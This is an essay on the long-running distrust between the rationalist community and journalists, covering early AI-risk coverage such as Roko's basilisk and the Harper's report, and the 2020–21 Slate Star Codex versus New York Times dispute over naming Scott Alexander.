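# Distrust between the rationalist community and the press, and its effect on coverage of AI risk

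## The rationalists and the press before 2020

The rationalist community is a network of blogs, forums and organisations whose members try to reason more clearly. Many of them fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Members of the community wrote much of the early material about that danger, so journalists covering AI risk often encountered them. The two groups have got on badly for more than a decade. Their best-known quarrel, between The New York Times and the blog Slate Star Codex, began in June 2020, but by then the rationalists were already wary of reporters, who had doubts about them too.

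### The community and its neighbours

The community grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who in 2000, aged twenty, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky believed at the time that he could speed up the creation of a superhuman intelligence. The institute later aimed to make sure that such a machine would share human values. In 2006 he began a long series of blog posts on cognitive bias, science and AI, which became the founding texts of a new forum, LessWrong, in 2009. An associated organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), taught the same habits of thought in workshops. The blog Slate Star Codex, which the psychiatrist Scott Siskind launched in 2013 under the pen name Scott Alexander, became a second gathering place.

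*Come With Us If You Want to Live*, a long report for Harper's Magazine (Frank, 2015), discussed a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers. Their average age was 27, 89% were men, 55% were American and 89% were atheists or agnostics. When they ranked the catastrophes most likely to kill at least nine-tenths of humanity before 2100, unfriendly AI came third, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse. Rogue AI was certainly Yudkowsky's overriding concern, but the ranking suggests that the forum's readers in 2013 saw it as one large worry among several. The movement is often summarized differently. Sam Kriss, for example, wrote in Harper's in March 2026, in a passage that the blog Delight Springs (2026) reproduces, that rogue superintelligence has been the rationalists' overriding concern since the mid-2000s.

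Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes it as adjacent to the rationalists, and many people moved between the two. In a 2017 survey of how effective altruists had first heard of the movement, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex were both among the top four answers. AI safety circles, meaning the researchers, advocates and funders who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, included people from both groups and many who belonged to neither.

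Frank came to the subject while following the politics of Silicon Valley. He found a link to LessWrong on the blog of Blake Masters, a law student who was posting notes on the investor Peter Thiel's lectures, but he tried to read the forum and failed. Then, at a futurist congress in New York in June 2013, Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, stopped him to talk, and a month later Frank visited MIRI's office in Berkeley. Other reporters soon had a simpler reason to look into the subject. In August 2014 Elon Musk read *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that humanity might turn out to be just a "boot loader" for digital minds. Anyone who asked where Musk's fear came from would fairly quickly find Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

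### What a reporter does and does not promise

Much of the later quarrel concerns newsroom practices that outsiders seldom know. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2006) describes that news agency's practices at length. Other newsrooms differ in detail, but the document is a fair guide to what American reporters consider normal.

It defines four terms of attribution. "On the record" means that the reporter may use the information and name the source. "Background" means that the reporter may publish the information on conditions negotiated with the source, who is usually identified by job rather than by name. "Deep background" means that the reporter may use the information but not attribute it to anyone. "Off the record" means that the information is not for publication. The reporter assumes that an interview is on the record, so a source who wants other terms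 should negotiate them at the start rather than after talking.

Even the agreed terms can mislead people, and AP (2024) still warned its staff that not everyone understands them in the same way. *Levels of attribution*, Oxford University Press' guide for journalism students, notes that the US State Department says reporters may not use off-the-record information in any way, whereas reporters sometimes treat it as a lead and take it to someone else. AP's rules permit this, so what a person says off the record can still be published even if the reporter keeps the agreement.

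Subjects do not get to see the article before it is published. Kent told interviewees in *What to expect when you're interviewed by AP* that the agency would not show them the story or a full list of questions, although a reporter might check a fact or a quotation with them. Journalists guard this rule because a subject who can edit a story controls it. After a Times article in 2012 revealed how many news organisations were letting sources approve quotations, several influential outlets publicly renounced the practice (Poynter, 2016). Refusing to share a draft can look careless, or worse, to someone used to circulating drafts for comment.

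Kent also warned that the reporter would seek out and include any other points of view on the subject. The same norm protects people from attack, since AP reporters must make a real effort to reach anyone a story shows in a bad light. It also means that a friendly interview about AI risk is likely to appear next to comments from someone who thinks the idea is silly.

Newsrooms prefer real names. AP asks for a source's full name and allows anonymity only for facts that it cannot get otherwise, never for opinions. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* describes the ideal as a report in which every piece of information comes from a named source speaking on the record. The Times tightened its policy in March 2016, when its executive editor, Dean Baquet, required a top editor to approve every use of an anonymous source (Poynter, 2016). But these rules cover people who supply information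 for a story. They do not plainly settle what a newspaper should call a writer who is the subject of the story and whom the public knows by a pen name. AP bans pseudonyms, but it does so in a passage on fabrication, to keep reporters from inventing people.

Reporters rarely control their headlines. The Dispatch's *The Writer of This Article Also Wrote This Headline and That's Rare* explains that a section editor or copy editor usually writes them. The words that most readers remember are therefore often written by someone who never met the people in the story. At NPR (2025), the reporter and editors tend to settle the wording together, but one of its editors contrasted this with newspapers, where a central desk traditionally wrote the headlines.

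### A basilisk, a magazine report and a good many robots

In July 2014 Slate published David Auerbach's article about Roko's basilisk, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko had used ideas from decision theory to argue that a sufficiently powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it and had not helped to create it. Merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger, so it was named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to LessWrong's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, users broadly rejected the argument because they thought such an AI would have no real reason to carry out its threat. Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years.

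Auerbach wrote that LessWrong's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk, and suggested that belief in it might be related to autism. He didn't address how many users believed in it, and the sneer about autism didn't belong in the article. Some other outlets then got the argument backwards, reporting that Roko wanted everyone to work for the future AI to escape its punishment. Roko actually concluded that nobody should build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

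Slate still had a story, because the founder of a website about calm reasoning had lost his temper and suppressed an argument. An outsider could reasonably infer that somebody there thought the argument was dangerous. Yudkowsky later called his reaction foolish. He said he had never thought Roko was right, but was appalled that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would post it in public. By then the ban had kept LessWrong's users from explaining themselves and left reporters to reconstruct the affair from rumours and fragments of deleted threads.

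The January 2015 Harper's report is much better, and harder to judge. Frank sat through a long-weekend CFAR workshop, interviewed Yudkowsky and got the central argument right. He explained Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine takes human beings apart for their atoms, which requires no malice, "only indifference to humanity". He also told readers that AI researchers did not agree that a runaway "intelligence explosion" was possible, or that a team of rationalists would be the best defence against one. Both statements were fair in 2015. He noticed that people at the workshop enjoyed finding one another and had a real interest in ideas they could test.

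Frank's descriptions of people grated. Yudkowsky appears as a heavy man who grimaces as if he had lost control of his face, and Vassar has a twitching eyelid and a jacket slightly too big for him. AP tells its reporters not to mock the people they quote, though it says in the same document that a speaker's body language can matter as much as the words. Magazine writers work under looser conventions than wire reporters, and Frank made himself a comic figure too. He arrived at MIRI in a T-shirt printed with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and got eight minutes of probability and game theory in return. But he also included a guest at the workshop's closing party wondering aloud whether effective, rational people would be there in the first place, and nobody in the article answers.

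The article is less reliable on politics. Its subtitle refers to "the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", but the figures Frank took from the LessWrong survey do not include the share of libertarians. They do include 42 people who wanted government by prediction market and 40 who called themselves reactionaries, each group under 3% of the total, and Frank gives a long and lurid description of the reactionaries. The article also covers Thiel, a cryptocurrency and a gathering in a Silicon Valley mansion where someone proposed that employers hire prostitutes for their mathematicians. Frank names neither MIRI nor CFAR as the host of that event, but a hurried reader could easily have attributed it to the rationalists.

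Frank told LessWrong's readers that he had not written the headlines, that a lot had been cut in editing, and that he did not regard the rationalists as typical of Silicon Valley. One reader called the article the best yet on their subculture. Another predicted that Harper's subscribers would forget the arguments and remember the man who could not control his face. The second view seems to have prevailed. *Call Them Rationalists*, a later essay from within the community, says *Come With Us If You Want to Live* is now "widely derided around here" and calls the derision partly deserved, especially for the physical descriptions.

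The title of Frank's report was a joke about *The Terminator*, the film in which a computer network called Skynet makes war on humanity. It brought to mind the very picture of AI risk that the article went on to correct. Through the 2010s, picture editors commonly illustrated articles about AI risk with a metal skull with red eyes, which irritated researchers whose argument did not depend on robots or on machines hating people. But the press did not invent the association. Frank's report opens at a technology meetup where a young man in the audience asks, apparently in earnest, "How much Skynet risk is there?"

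The British science journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his 2019 book on the rationalists and AI, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, from Yudkowsky's line about a machine that neither loves nor hates people but has other uses for their atoms. The title put the indifference argument on the cover, but Chivers had a whole book to explain it, far more space than the page most reporters had.

### Why rationalists and effective altruists grew cautious

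Rationalists called their reaction to such coverage the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, which the novelist Crichton (2002) described and named in *Why Speculate*, a speech he gave that April. A reader opens the newspaper to an article on a subject he knows well and finds that the journalist has understood nothing, perhaps even reversed cause and effect. He then turns the page and trusts the report on Palestine. Crichton said he had named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann because they had once discussed it and a famous name would make it sound more important.

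The Gell-Mann effect comes from a speech in which Crichton attacked speculation about the future. He announced at the outset that he would offer "bald assertions" without any facts. He was as scornful of professional futurists as of newspapers, and compared the media to a bearded man on the pavement proclaiming the end of the world. A community best known for forecasting a catastrophe could hardly adopt the whole of that argument. The part it did adopt, the Gell-Mann effect, also has a gap. Errors in a newspaper's physics coverage are evidence about its foreign coverage only if the same weaknesses affect both, and a paper may well have better foreign correspondents than science reporters. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* notes that people around LessWrong cite the effect widely, but reports that press coverage of the writer's own fields was mostly accurate. This is one person's experience,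 as Crichton's was. The writer suspects that people enjoy catching journalists out and remember the times they managed it.

Effective altruists had a more careful theory, which Vaughan (2017) set out in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written in May 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations. "Fidelity" means how much of an idea is preserved when one person passes it to another, and the comparison is with the children's game in which a whispered sentence is garbled by the time it reaches the last player. The model has four criteria for a channel: how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can treat them, whether people in that setting are disposed to change their minds, and how much feedback they get. A political argument on Twitter fails all four, while a long conversation does well.

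*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* uses "earning to give" as its worked example. This is the proposal that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The full case involves comparative advantage and the question of who would otherwise fill the job, among other things, and the philosopher Will MacAskill had spent 15 journal pages on it. Newspapers turned it into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan did not blame the reporters much. MacAskill and others had given those interviews knowing that the idea would lose nuance, and had reached far more people than any philosophy paper could. But Vaughan argued that the coverage had done more harm than it seemed to, and said that CEA had therefore grown sceptical of the mass media.

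The reason comes from a second model, by CEA's Owen Cotton-Barratt, which sorts people by how much they know of a set of ideas (awareness) and how warmly they feel towards them (inclination). Suppose that many people would like an idea if they understood it, but they first hear of it through a crude headline. A few join at once. The rest become aware of the idea without warming to it, and a better explanation must then overcome the opinion they have already formed. Publicity can therefore bring in more supporters this year but reduce the number the idea could ever win.

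The model depends on how firmly first impressions stick, which it assumes without measuring. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* acknowledges that each of its simple models captures one side of the matter and hides others. Roko's basilisk is at least a striking case in the model's favour. It returned to the news when it emerged that it had brought Musk and the singer Grimes together, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained it to a new public. A scholarly article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treated it as a form of implicit religion. As late as July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeated the verdict of a critic, Carl Brown, who called the basilisk an unhinged "belief" and quoted Chivers's book to show what it was. The quoted passage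 sets out the argument but does not show that anybody accepted it. A story about a vengeful machine is also unusually easy to remember, so its persistence does not show that a dull misunderstanding would last as long.

Some effective altruists thought this caution was excessive. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by a campaigner with more than six years' experience of social media, broadly supported the model but objected to how the movement was applying it. Vaughan later conceded that the original post had not considered that some misunderstandings do far more harm than others, and thought that a simple message about giving effectively to charity was fairly safe to spread. AI risk was arguably less safe, because the garbled version was about a killer robot and made the whole subject look childish. The model also covered little of what happens when experts refuse interviews, although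 the article usually appears anyway. Kent tells interviewees that if they decline to comment, AP will report that they declined.

### The case for scrutiny

Reporters had their own reasons to be wary, and their job was to cover the rationalists' ambitions as well as their technical arguments about AI. The rationalists were a small group, mostly young men, who believed that the survival of the species might depend on work that they and a few friends were doing. They had also begun to attract serious money, and MIRI's annual revenue passed $1 million in 2012. Vassar told Frank that his people, "the fragments of the world," should lead the way through a total cultural transition between about 2020 and 2035. Geoff Anders, who taught a class at the CFAR workshop, ran a group whose published plan had nearly 300 steps, one of which called for more than 2,000 benevolent people to seek enough power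 to guide the world.

Rationalists replied that such reporting never addressed their argument, because people's clothes have no bearing on whether a machine with the wrong goal would destroy humanity. Alexander made a related complaint in Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), which parodies a critic who has read nothing by rationalists. The critic says that rationalists think themselves perfectly rational, believe that raw intelligence can replace expertise, and want to throw out everything that scholars did before them. Kriss's 2026 article makes the last charge almost word for word, claiming that rationalists want to abandon all existing ways of acquiring knowledge. Frank's reporting is evidence against that charge. The workshop he attended relied heavily on research by the Nobel laureate psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and one of its founders wept with gratitude to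 Kahneman in the closing speech.

Alexander was right about the lazy critics, but the reply does not answer the careful ones. Few readers of a general magazine can check an argument about superintelligence. When the specialists disagree, as they did in 2015, readers have to decide whom to believe, so it matters who is talking, who pays them, what else they believe and how they treat a colleague who says something alarming. Frank's account of Vassar's ambitions helps readers decide, unlike his account of Vassar's eyelid.

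Relations between the technology industry and the press worsened after the US election of 2016 and the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when it emerged that the political consultancy had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Newspapers covered the industry much more harshly, and some founders and investors came to see reporters as adversaries. Many rationalists worked in the industry and heard its complaints about journalists well before a Times reporter took an interest in Slate Star Codex.

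## June 2020: a blogger deletes his blog to keep his name out of the Times

The reporter was Cade Metz, who covered technology for the Times. A reader of Slate Star Codex had told him that the blog was interesting and that he should write about it. Alexander wrote about this in *Still Alive*, the Astral Codex Ten essay that marked his return to blogging in January 2021, and told readers who suspected a plot that they were wrong. By then he had deleted Slate Star Codex, left his job and given up his anonymity.

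### A friendly article and a surname

Metz spent much of June 2020 interviewing people who knew the community, including Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and friend of Alexander's who trusted Metz because of his reporting on quantum computing. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, Aaronson recalled spending a couple of hours on the phone with Metz, explaining the rationalists and why the blog appealed to so many people. When word of the interviews got round, "a huge panic arose" that Metz was planning a hit piece. Aaronson told Alexander and others that Metz meant well and that everyone should talk to him openly. Many readers distrusted Metz before there was any dispute over Alexander's name. The economist David Friedman, who often commented on the blog, told the Washington Free Beacon that many thought even a friendly Times article would do harm, and many worried that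 Metz was only pretending to be friendly.

In the post that replaced his blog, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz planned a mostly positive piece about the blog as an interesting gathering place for people in technology that had been ahead of the curve on some aspects of the coronavirus. Eight months later, in *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander added that Metz's pitch had concerned his early warnings about the pandemic and his advice to wear masks, and that he did not know whether it was sincere. The pitch did not involve AI in either account.

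Alexander asked at the outset whether the article would include his surname, and the two men never got past the subject to an interview. Metz consulted his editor, then told Alexander that the article could not run without it. Metz said he was really sorry, and Alexander told the Free Beacon that he believed him. In the first version of his protest post, Alexander wrote that when he described his fears, Metz replied that he had enemies too. *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (Keys, 2020) notes that Alexander removed the line the next day.

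Late on Monday 22 June, Alexander replaced all of Slate Star Codex, 1,557 posts by his own count, with a single post. He reasoned that without a blog the Times would have no story, or would at least have to discuss its own treatment of bloggers. He had kept a backup, and offered to restore everything if the paper promised not to print his name and to reconsider what he called its "strategy of doxxing random bloggers for clicks".

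### The campaign

In the post, Alexander asked readers to complain to the paper's technology editor, Pui-Wing Tam, and gave her email address. He asked them to be polite, since he did not know whether Tam had taken part in the decision. He also suggested that important people in technology, with whom her section might want good relations, say who they were. He did not name Metz, but Aaronson did the next day. When a reader raised this, Aaronson explained that the name was already easy to find on the blog's Reddit forum and that Metz would soon have signed the article anyway.

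The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a friend of Alexander's, published his email to Tam in *New York Times, Please Do Not Threaten The Safety of Scott Alexander* (Zvi, 2020). He told her that most of the best writers on the internet read the blog, and that her paper's actions would create "large-scale permanent hostility to reporters". This was both a threat and a forecast, and the forecast was fairly accurate. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (ZMD, 2024), from March 2024, ZMD told Metz that people in rationalist circles still advised one another not to talk to journalists, and that some warned against him in particular.

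Ben Pace and Rob Bensinger helped to set up a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, and worked with Sarah Haider and Tanner Greer, who had been organising another. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the investor Paul Graham signed early. By his own count, Alexander later reported 7,500 signatures and 513,000 readers of his protest post. He gave the number of cancelled subscriptions only as "hundreds (thousands?)", but had heard that the paper's customer service agents were asking callers whether this was about "that blog thing".

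Some people wanted to go further and boycott the Times. A commenter on Aaronson's post listed steps readers could take, starting with cancelling their subscriptions and then refusing to talk to any Times reporter. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that various technology figures had started a campaign to stop giving the paper interviews. He also heard from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, an outspoken enemy of the corporate media, and joked that the Geneva Convention ruled out Srinivasan's ideas for dealing with journalists. A boycott would affect every reporter at the paper, including several who privately sympathised with Alexander.

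Tam was the person most directly affected. Alexander had assumed that a Times editor, like a senator, had staff to sort her mail, but he had directed somewhere between hundreds and thousands of emails to the work inbox of "some normal person with a finite number of flunkies". His request for politeness affected the tone of the messages but not their number. In January he wrote that this had probably been harrowing, and apologised.

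*Slate Star Codex, EA, and self-reflection*, a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had worked for several effective altruist organisations, made a more serious charge. It alleged that the blog's community had harassed Tam and Metz, and that several people had threatened to publish their addresses or to attack them. Commenters disputed this. One had looked at the evidence for the attacks on Tam and found five tweets from obscure accounts, none of which belonged to anyone prominent in effective altruism. Some strangers may well have behaved viciously, but five tweets are not enough to show that the community was responsible. The flood of email is better established, since the man who caused it admitted it.

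Some Times employees objected too. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* describes an argument on an internal message board with more than 2,000 members, where technology and product staff asked why their paper was "doxxing" a blogger. Several colleagues rejected the word, because people generally use it for exposing someone in order to encourage harassment. *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy*, a post on the legal scholars' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that naming Alexander would have broken no law and that nobody has a clear definition of doxxing. The campaign's use of the word made a newspaper's decision to name the subject of an article sound like an attack by an internet mob, which left people who accepted the label with little to argue about.

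No article appeared that summer. In a September update, carried by the SSC Podcast (2020), Alexander said he had heard nothing from the Times, though it had approached an acquaintance of his for another interview in August. His enemies had learned from his protest exactly what would hurt him, and some were posting his surname all over Twitter. He called anonymity a losing battle and arranged to leave his employer gradually. In January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters, and announced that he was opening his own psychiatric practice. He signed the first essay with his real name. He also wrote that the Times had done the right thing by dropping its article, but the paper published it in February.

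### Why the Times would print the name

In June 2020, Times spokespeople gave several outlets the same short statement, saying that the paper does not discuss what it may publish and that when it reports on "newsworthy or influential figures" it aims to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can. Metz gave a fuller argument when he met ZMD in March 2024.

Metz said the Times would not have written about some random man in the street, but his reporting had shown that Alexander was influential, and the reaction to the blog's deletion made this "super clear". He argued that once a person is worth writing about, a newspaper should withhold facts only for a really good reason, such as the subject being in a war zone or in real danger. The paper had discussed the case many times and decided that Alexander's reasons did not qualify. Metz said Alexander's duties as a psychiatrist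 were Alexander's own concern, since he had chosen to become a very popular blogger. Metz also said that he had found the surname in less than five minutes, and that a paper stops serving its purpose when it leaves out what is obvious.

Alexander's influence is hard to deny. The Free Beacon reported about 20,000 visits a day to the blog, and Metz pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI had mentioned it in its response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. That influence justifies an article about Alexander's writing, but it does not necessarily justify printing his surname. When ZMD asked Metz what public interest the surname served, Metz explained why Alexander mattered. Readers would have learned nothing from the surname about the blog's ideas or its following in Silicon Valley. Someone might have used it to check his medical credentials or look into his past. Those are respectable reasons for naming people,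 but Metz did not give them.

The argument that his real name could be found in five minutes is weaker than it looks. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, took about half an hour to do the same search and thought that many people would be quicker. These searches all started from the pen name, but Alexander was worried about people who started from his real name, such as a patient or an employer who typed it into a search engine. He had left old material under his real name online so that a casual searcher would find that instead of the blog. It is uncertain how well this worked. Two commenters on Aaronson's post searched for his real name in June 2020, and one found the blog immediately while the other did not. An article in the Times that gave his real name would have connected the two names for everyone.

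Metz's demand for a really good reason deserves to be taken seriously, because a newspaper that let its subjects choose which facts to print would be of little use to readers. Journalists who wrote to Alexander made the same case more gently. They told him that reporting means disclosing things people would rather keep quiet, and that reporters have always tried to identify figures such as Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate affair, or Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. But Keys quoted a 2017 article in which Philip Corbett, the paper's standards editor, described a looser test than Metz's war zone. Corbett wrote that the Times has to balance fairness and privacy against its main goal of telling readers what it knows, and he included people worried about their safety among the hard cases.

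### Why Alexander wanted it left out

The Daily Wire's *New York Times Says It Will Out Blogger, Causing Him To Shutter His Website* quotes at length the two practical reasons Alexander gave in June for wanting his name kept out of the Times. The first was his work as a psychiatrist. Psychiatrists try to keep their private lives from their patients, and his patients ranged from far-left anarchists to "far-right gun nuts". He doubted that they could deal with him in a normal therapeutic way if he became a national figure. He also feared that his clinic would let him go, leaving hundreds of patients looking for care.

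The other reason was safety, as Alexander had received death threats. Someone on a forum hostile to psychiatry had offered a bounty for damaging information about him, and angry readers had called his workplace posing as dissatisfied patients. One member of the blog's community had been "swatted", meaning a hoaxer had sent armed police to their home. Alexander lived with ten housemates, including an infant and a three-year-old.

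Even his friends did not accept all of this. Aaronson thought the world already had plenty of psychiatrists whose patients knew little about them, and asked whether it would be so terrible to have one with a public persona, whom some patients might seek out because of his writing. A commenter replied that Alexander's existing patients had not chosen him for his writing. One of ZMD's readers argued that patients might reasonably want to know what their psychiatrist wrote in public, because they cannot easily judge the quality of therapy themselves. This objection has some force, but it would apply to any therapist with a private opinion, and it was not part of Metz's argument.

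Alexander himself did the most to weaken the practical case for his anonymity. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had once blogged under his real name, and that an interviewer for his dream job had found the blog and questioned whether it made him unprofessional. He failed to get a training post that year and nearly gave up medicine. He then deleted the blog, started another under a pen name, and was hired the following year. The experience left him with what he called a phobia of exposure. But he wrote that he disliked death threats about as much as anyone would, and that the people making them were probably harmless. Anonymity let him feel "safe and comfortable", but he did not think he literally needed it to stay alive. He felt bad about having recruited his readers "on false pretenses".

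That is a large concession, because Alexander had told readers in the headline of his June post that the Times was threatening his safety, and thousands of them had acted on it. Jackson had warned at the time that people rushing to defend him were relying on their long acquaintance with him and his work, and that outsiders might want more than his word. The warning holds up well, although Alexander himself supplied the missing evidence.

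The remaining dispute was over who had to justify what. Alexander wrote that the Times assumed it had a right to name him unless he proved he was a perfect victim, while he believed he had a right to anonymity unless the paper made a case for ending it. He compared the Times to a powerful man who proposes to kick people in the groin and agrees to spare only those with a doctor's note predicting permanent damage, even though people without a note can also object to being kicked.

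Alexander was content for reporters to print his age, profession and city, and he allowed that a compelling public interest could override a pen name, but he rejected the idea that influence was such an interest. Most people do not set out to become influential, he wrote. They start a small blog, gradually gain readers, and at some point have lost their protection without having done anything wrong. Emails from graduate students, socialists and transgender bloggers, some of whom had deleted their own blogs out of fear, had persuaded him that the point mattered to others.

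So each side had a presumption that allowed exceptions. Neither had much evidence, since Metz did not show what readers would gain from the surname and Alexander did not show that losing his anonymity would ruin him. When evidence is that weak, people decide by their presumptions, which helps explain why neither side could understand the other's obstinacy.

Alexander's presumption would also appeal to dishonest people. In the week of the deletion, Hochstein, the executive editor of the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, committed his newsroom to something close to it in *Why CoinDesk Respects Pseudonymity*. The writer David Gerard replied in *CoinDesk's new scammer identity protection rule* that this would enable fraud in a business full of swindlers, and insisted that naming the people behind a financial scheme is journalism, not doxxing. Alexander's exception for a real public interest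 would cover most such cases, because a reporter can investigate first and decide afterwards whether the name is worth printing. The same test favours leaving out Alexander's own surname, because the risk to his job and peace of mind, though unprovable, outweighs a fact that does nothing for the reader.

### A rule that few could describe

Alexander reported that Metz had presented the naming as Times policy, which he could not change. Critics immediately searched the paper's archive for exceptions, but many of those they found are irrelevant because they involved sources for stories about something else. The Free Beacon listed an Apple executive whom the Times left unnamed "for privacy reasons" in 2018, and a woman to whom it granted anonymity in 2015 because she had always wanted to be an anonymous source. Another such source was "bean", a pseudonymous contributor to Slate Star Codex who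 said that Metz had readily agreed to use his pen name. Jackson also distinguished such sources from the subject of an article.

The street artist Banksy was another popular example. The Daily Wire claimed that the Times had never revealed his name, but a commenter on Aaronson's post found a 2016 Times article about scientists who thought they had identified him.

The Times's treatment of Virgil Texas, a host of the left-wing podcast *Chapo Trap House*, is much harder to explain away. In February 2020 the paper profiled the show and called him by that pseudonym. Like Alexander, he was the subject of an article, had a large following, and was known to the public by a pseudonym. On 23 June, at the height of the row, the paper also ran a story about women who stream video games. kopochameleon (2020), a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted its explanation that the streamers had not given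 the Times their legal names, and that women who had used theirs in the past had suffered harassment and doxxing. The paper could perhaps have argued that these women's case differed from Alexander's because it did not know their names, or because the danger to them was better documented, but it did not make either argument in public.

The Times's own journalists did not agree on what the rule was either. Four of them wrote to Alexander to express sympathy and explain the paper's standards, and each gave a different explanation. They disagreed about whether Metz was following the rules or flagrantly breaking them, and even about whether any rules applied. This is Alexander's account, but former employees were just as confused in Facebook posts that the Free Beacon saw. One editor guessed that some Times writers "make up unbreakable rules without consulting their editors". A photographer had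 always thought that the paper called people whatever they wanted to be called.

Alexander's best guess was that the Times did have a guideline telling reporters to give a subject's real name if they knew it, with exceptions for a few sympathetic groups such as sex workers. He thought he had the bad luck to get an editor who followed it strictly. This fits Metz's apology in June 2020, but it fits less well with Metz's 2024 account of "countless discussions" and a decision. Alexander had also heard that reporters at the paper were debating whether he really needed anonymity, which would have been pointless if his need could not affect the result. The Times probably had a strong habit of naming people and some freedom to make exceptions. If so, it owed Alexander a reason for not making one in his case, beyond citing "policy".

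### Doubts among the rationalists

The rationalist community prided itself on treating opponents fairly, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that it would treat the Times that way. He wrote on LessWrong that Alexander was the most politically charitable person he knew, and that driving him off the internet was terrible. He thought it would also be terrible if Alexander's admirers forgot what he had taught them and leapt to the conclusion that the Times was evil or selfish. He asked whether they could imagine a reasonable disagreement about when to reveal a name. He also asked whether they would "cancel" the paper if they had the power, and suspected that they would not give its reasons a fair hearing first.

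One reader answered that there was nothing to be charitable about, because the Times had given no reason except a policy it plainly did not always follow. That was a fair description of the public record in June 2020, but a press office's silence is poor evidence of malice. Another reader defended the campaign as a boycott, which puts pressure on an organisation, whereas cancelling someone harms an individual who never chose to be involved. The campaign's emails went to an individual, Tam, which weakens that distinction.

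Another comment on the forum recalled that in 2009 Slate had printed the real name of a blogger known as hilzoy, apparently without realising that she minded. She asked the magazine to remove it, but its rule was to change published articles only to correct errors, and her name was not an error. The commenter concluded that the press has its own customs and does not much care how they affect the people it covers. Alexander came to a similar view, and found the indifference more infuriating than hatred. The main emotion he could detect at the Times was annoyance that he was making such a fuss.

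### The New Yorker's reading

On 9 July 2020, before the Times had published its own article, The New Yorker ran a long one on the affair, *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (Lewis-Kraus, 2020). According to its subtitle, the article is about how a blogger became "a mascot and martyr" in a struggle against the Times. Friedman summarised it in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, calling it perceptive and reasonably fair. He wrote that its criticism fell mostly on people in Silicon Valley who had overreacted, as part of a wider conflict between the technology industry and the media.

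Friedman was not neutral. He had emailed Metz to say that many people online considered doxxing only slightly better than throwing a brick through someone's window, so his approval of an article that criticised his own side carries some weight. The web writer M. C. de Marco, who followed the story at the time, found a similar response among the blog's displaced readers, describing their reactions in *Scooped* (2020) as mostly positive on Reddit and more mixed on Hacker News. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*, written after the Times had published, rates Lewis-Kraus's essay as probably the best neutral account. Metz disagreed, telling ZMD in 2024 that he did not think The New Yorker had been fair to his point of view.

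Lewis-Kraus's reading explains the reaction to the dispute better than the dispute itself. Founders and investors who already regarded reporters as enemies saw Alexander as a sympathetic victim, and the calls to stop giving the Times interviews came from their circles. But Alexander had never worked in the technology industry, and he blamed the dispute on a guideline and bad luck. His supporters also included the philosopher Peter Singer, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and an unknown number of Times staff, who could believe that a psychiatrist should keep his pen name without being hostile to the press.

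Lewis-Kraus also left out Alexander's surname, though he wrote a magazine-length article about the blog, its author and the fight over the blogger's identity. Readers who had worried about the name were pleased that he left it out.

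## February 2021: the Times article and the fight over its accuracy

The Times published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" on 13 February 2021, about three weeks after Alexander started blogging again under his real name. Alexander replied within a day, and other writers soon joined in. Tanner Greer, an essayist who had helped with the June petition, listed twelve of them on his blog, The Scholar's Stage: eight against the Times, three for it and one in between.

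Few of the article's critics accused Metz of making things up. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), Aaronson wrote that the article made no false statements but constantly insinuated "nefarious beliefs and motives" through its word choice and omissions. Most of the fight over its accuracy was therefore about the impression its true statements gave readers.

### What Metz wrote

Metz began in a fairly friendly way. He called the blog's style "erudite, funny, strange and astoundingly verbose" and said that its comment section attracted an unusually wide range of people. He quoted Friedman as saying that the regulars ranged from communists to anarcho-capitalists and included a rocket scientist and a plumber. In the next paragraph, which Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* reproduces, Metz added that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists".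 Friedman later complained, in a comment on Greer's post, that Metz had put this between two of Friedman's statements, so that a careless reader would think Friedman had said it.

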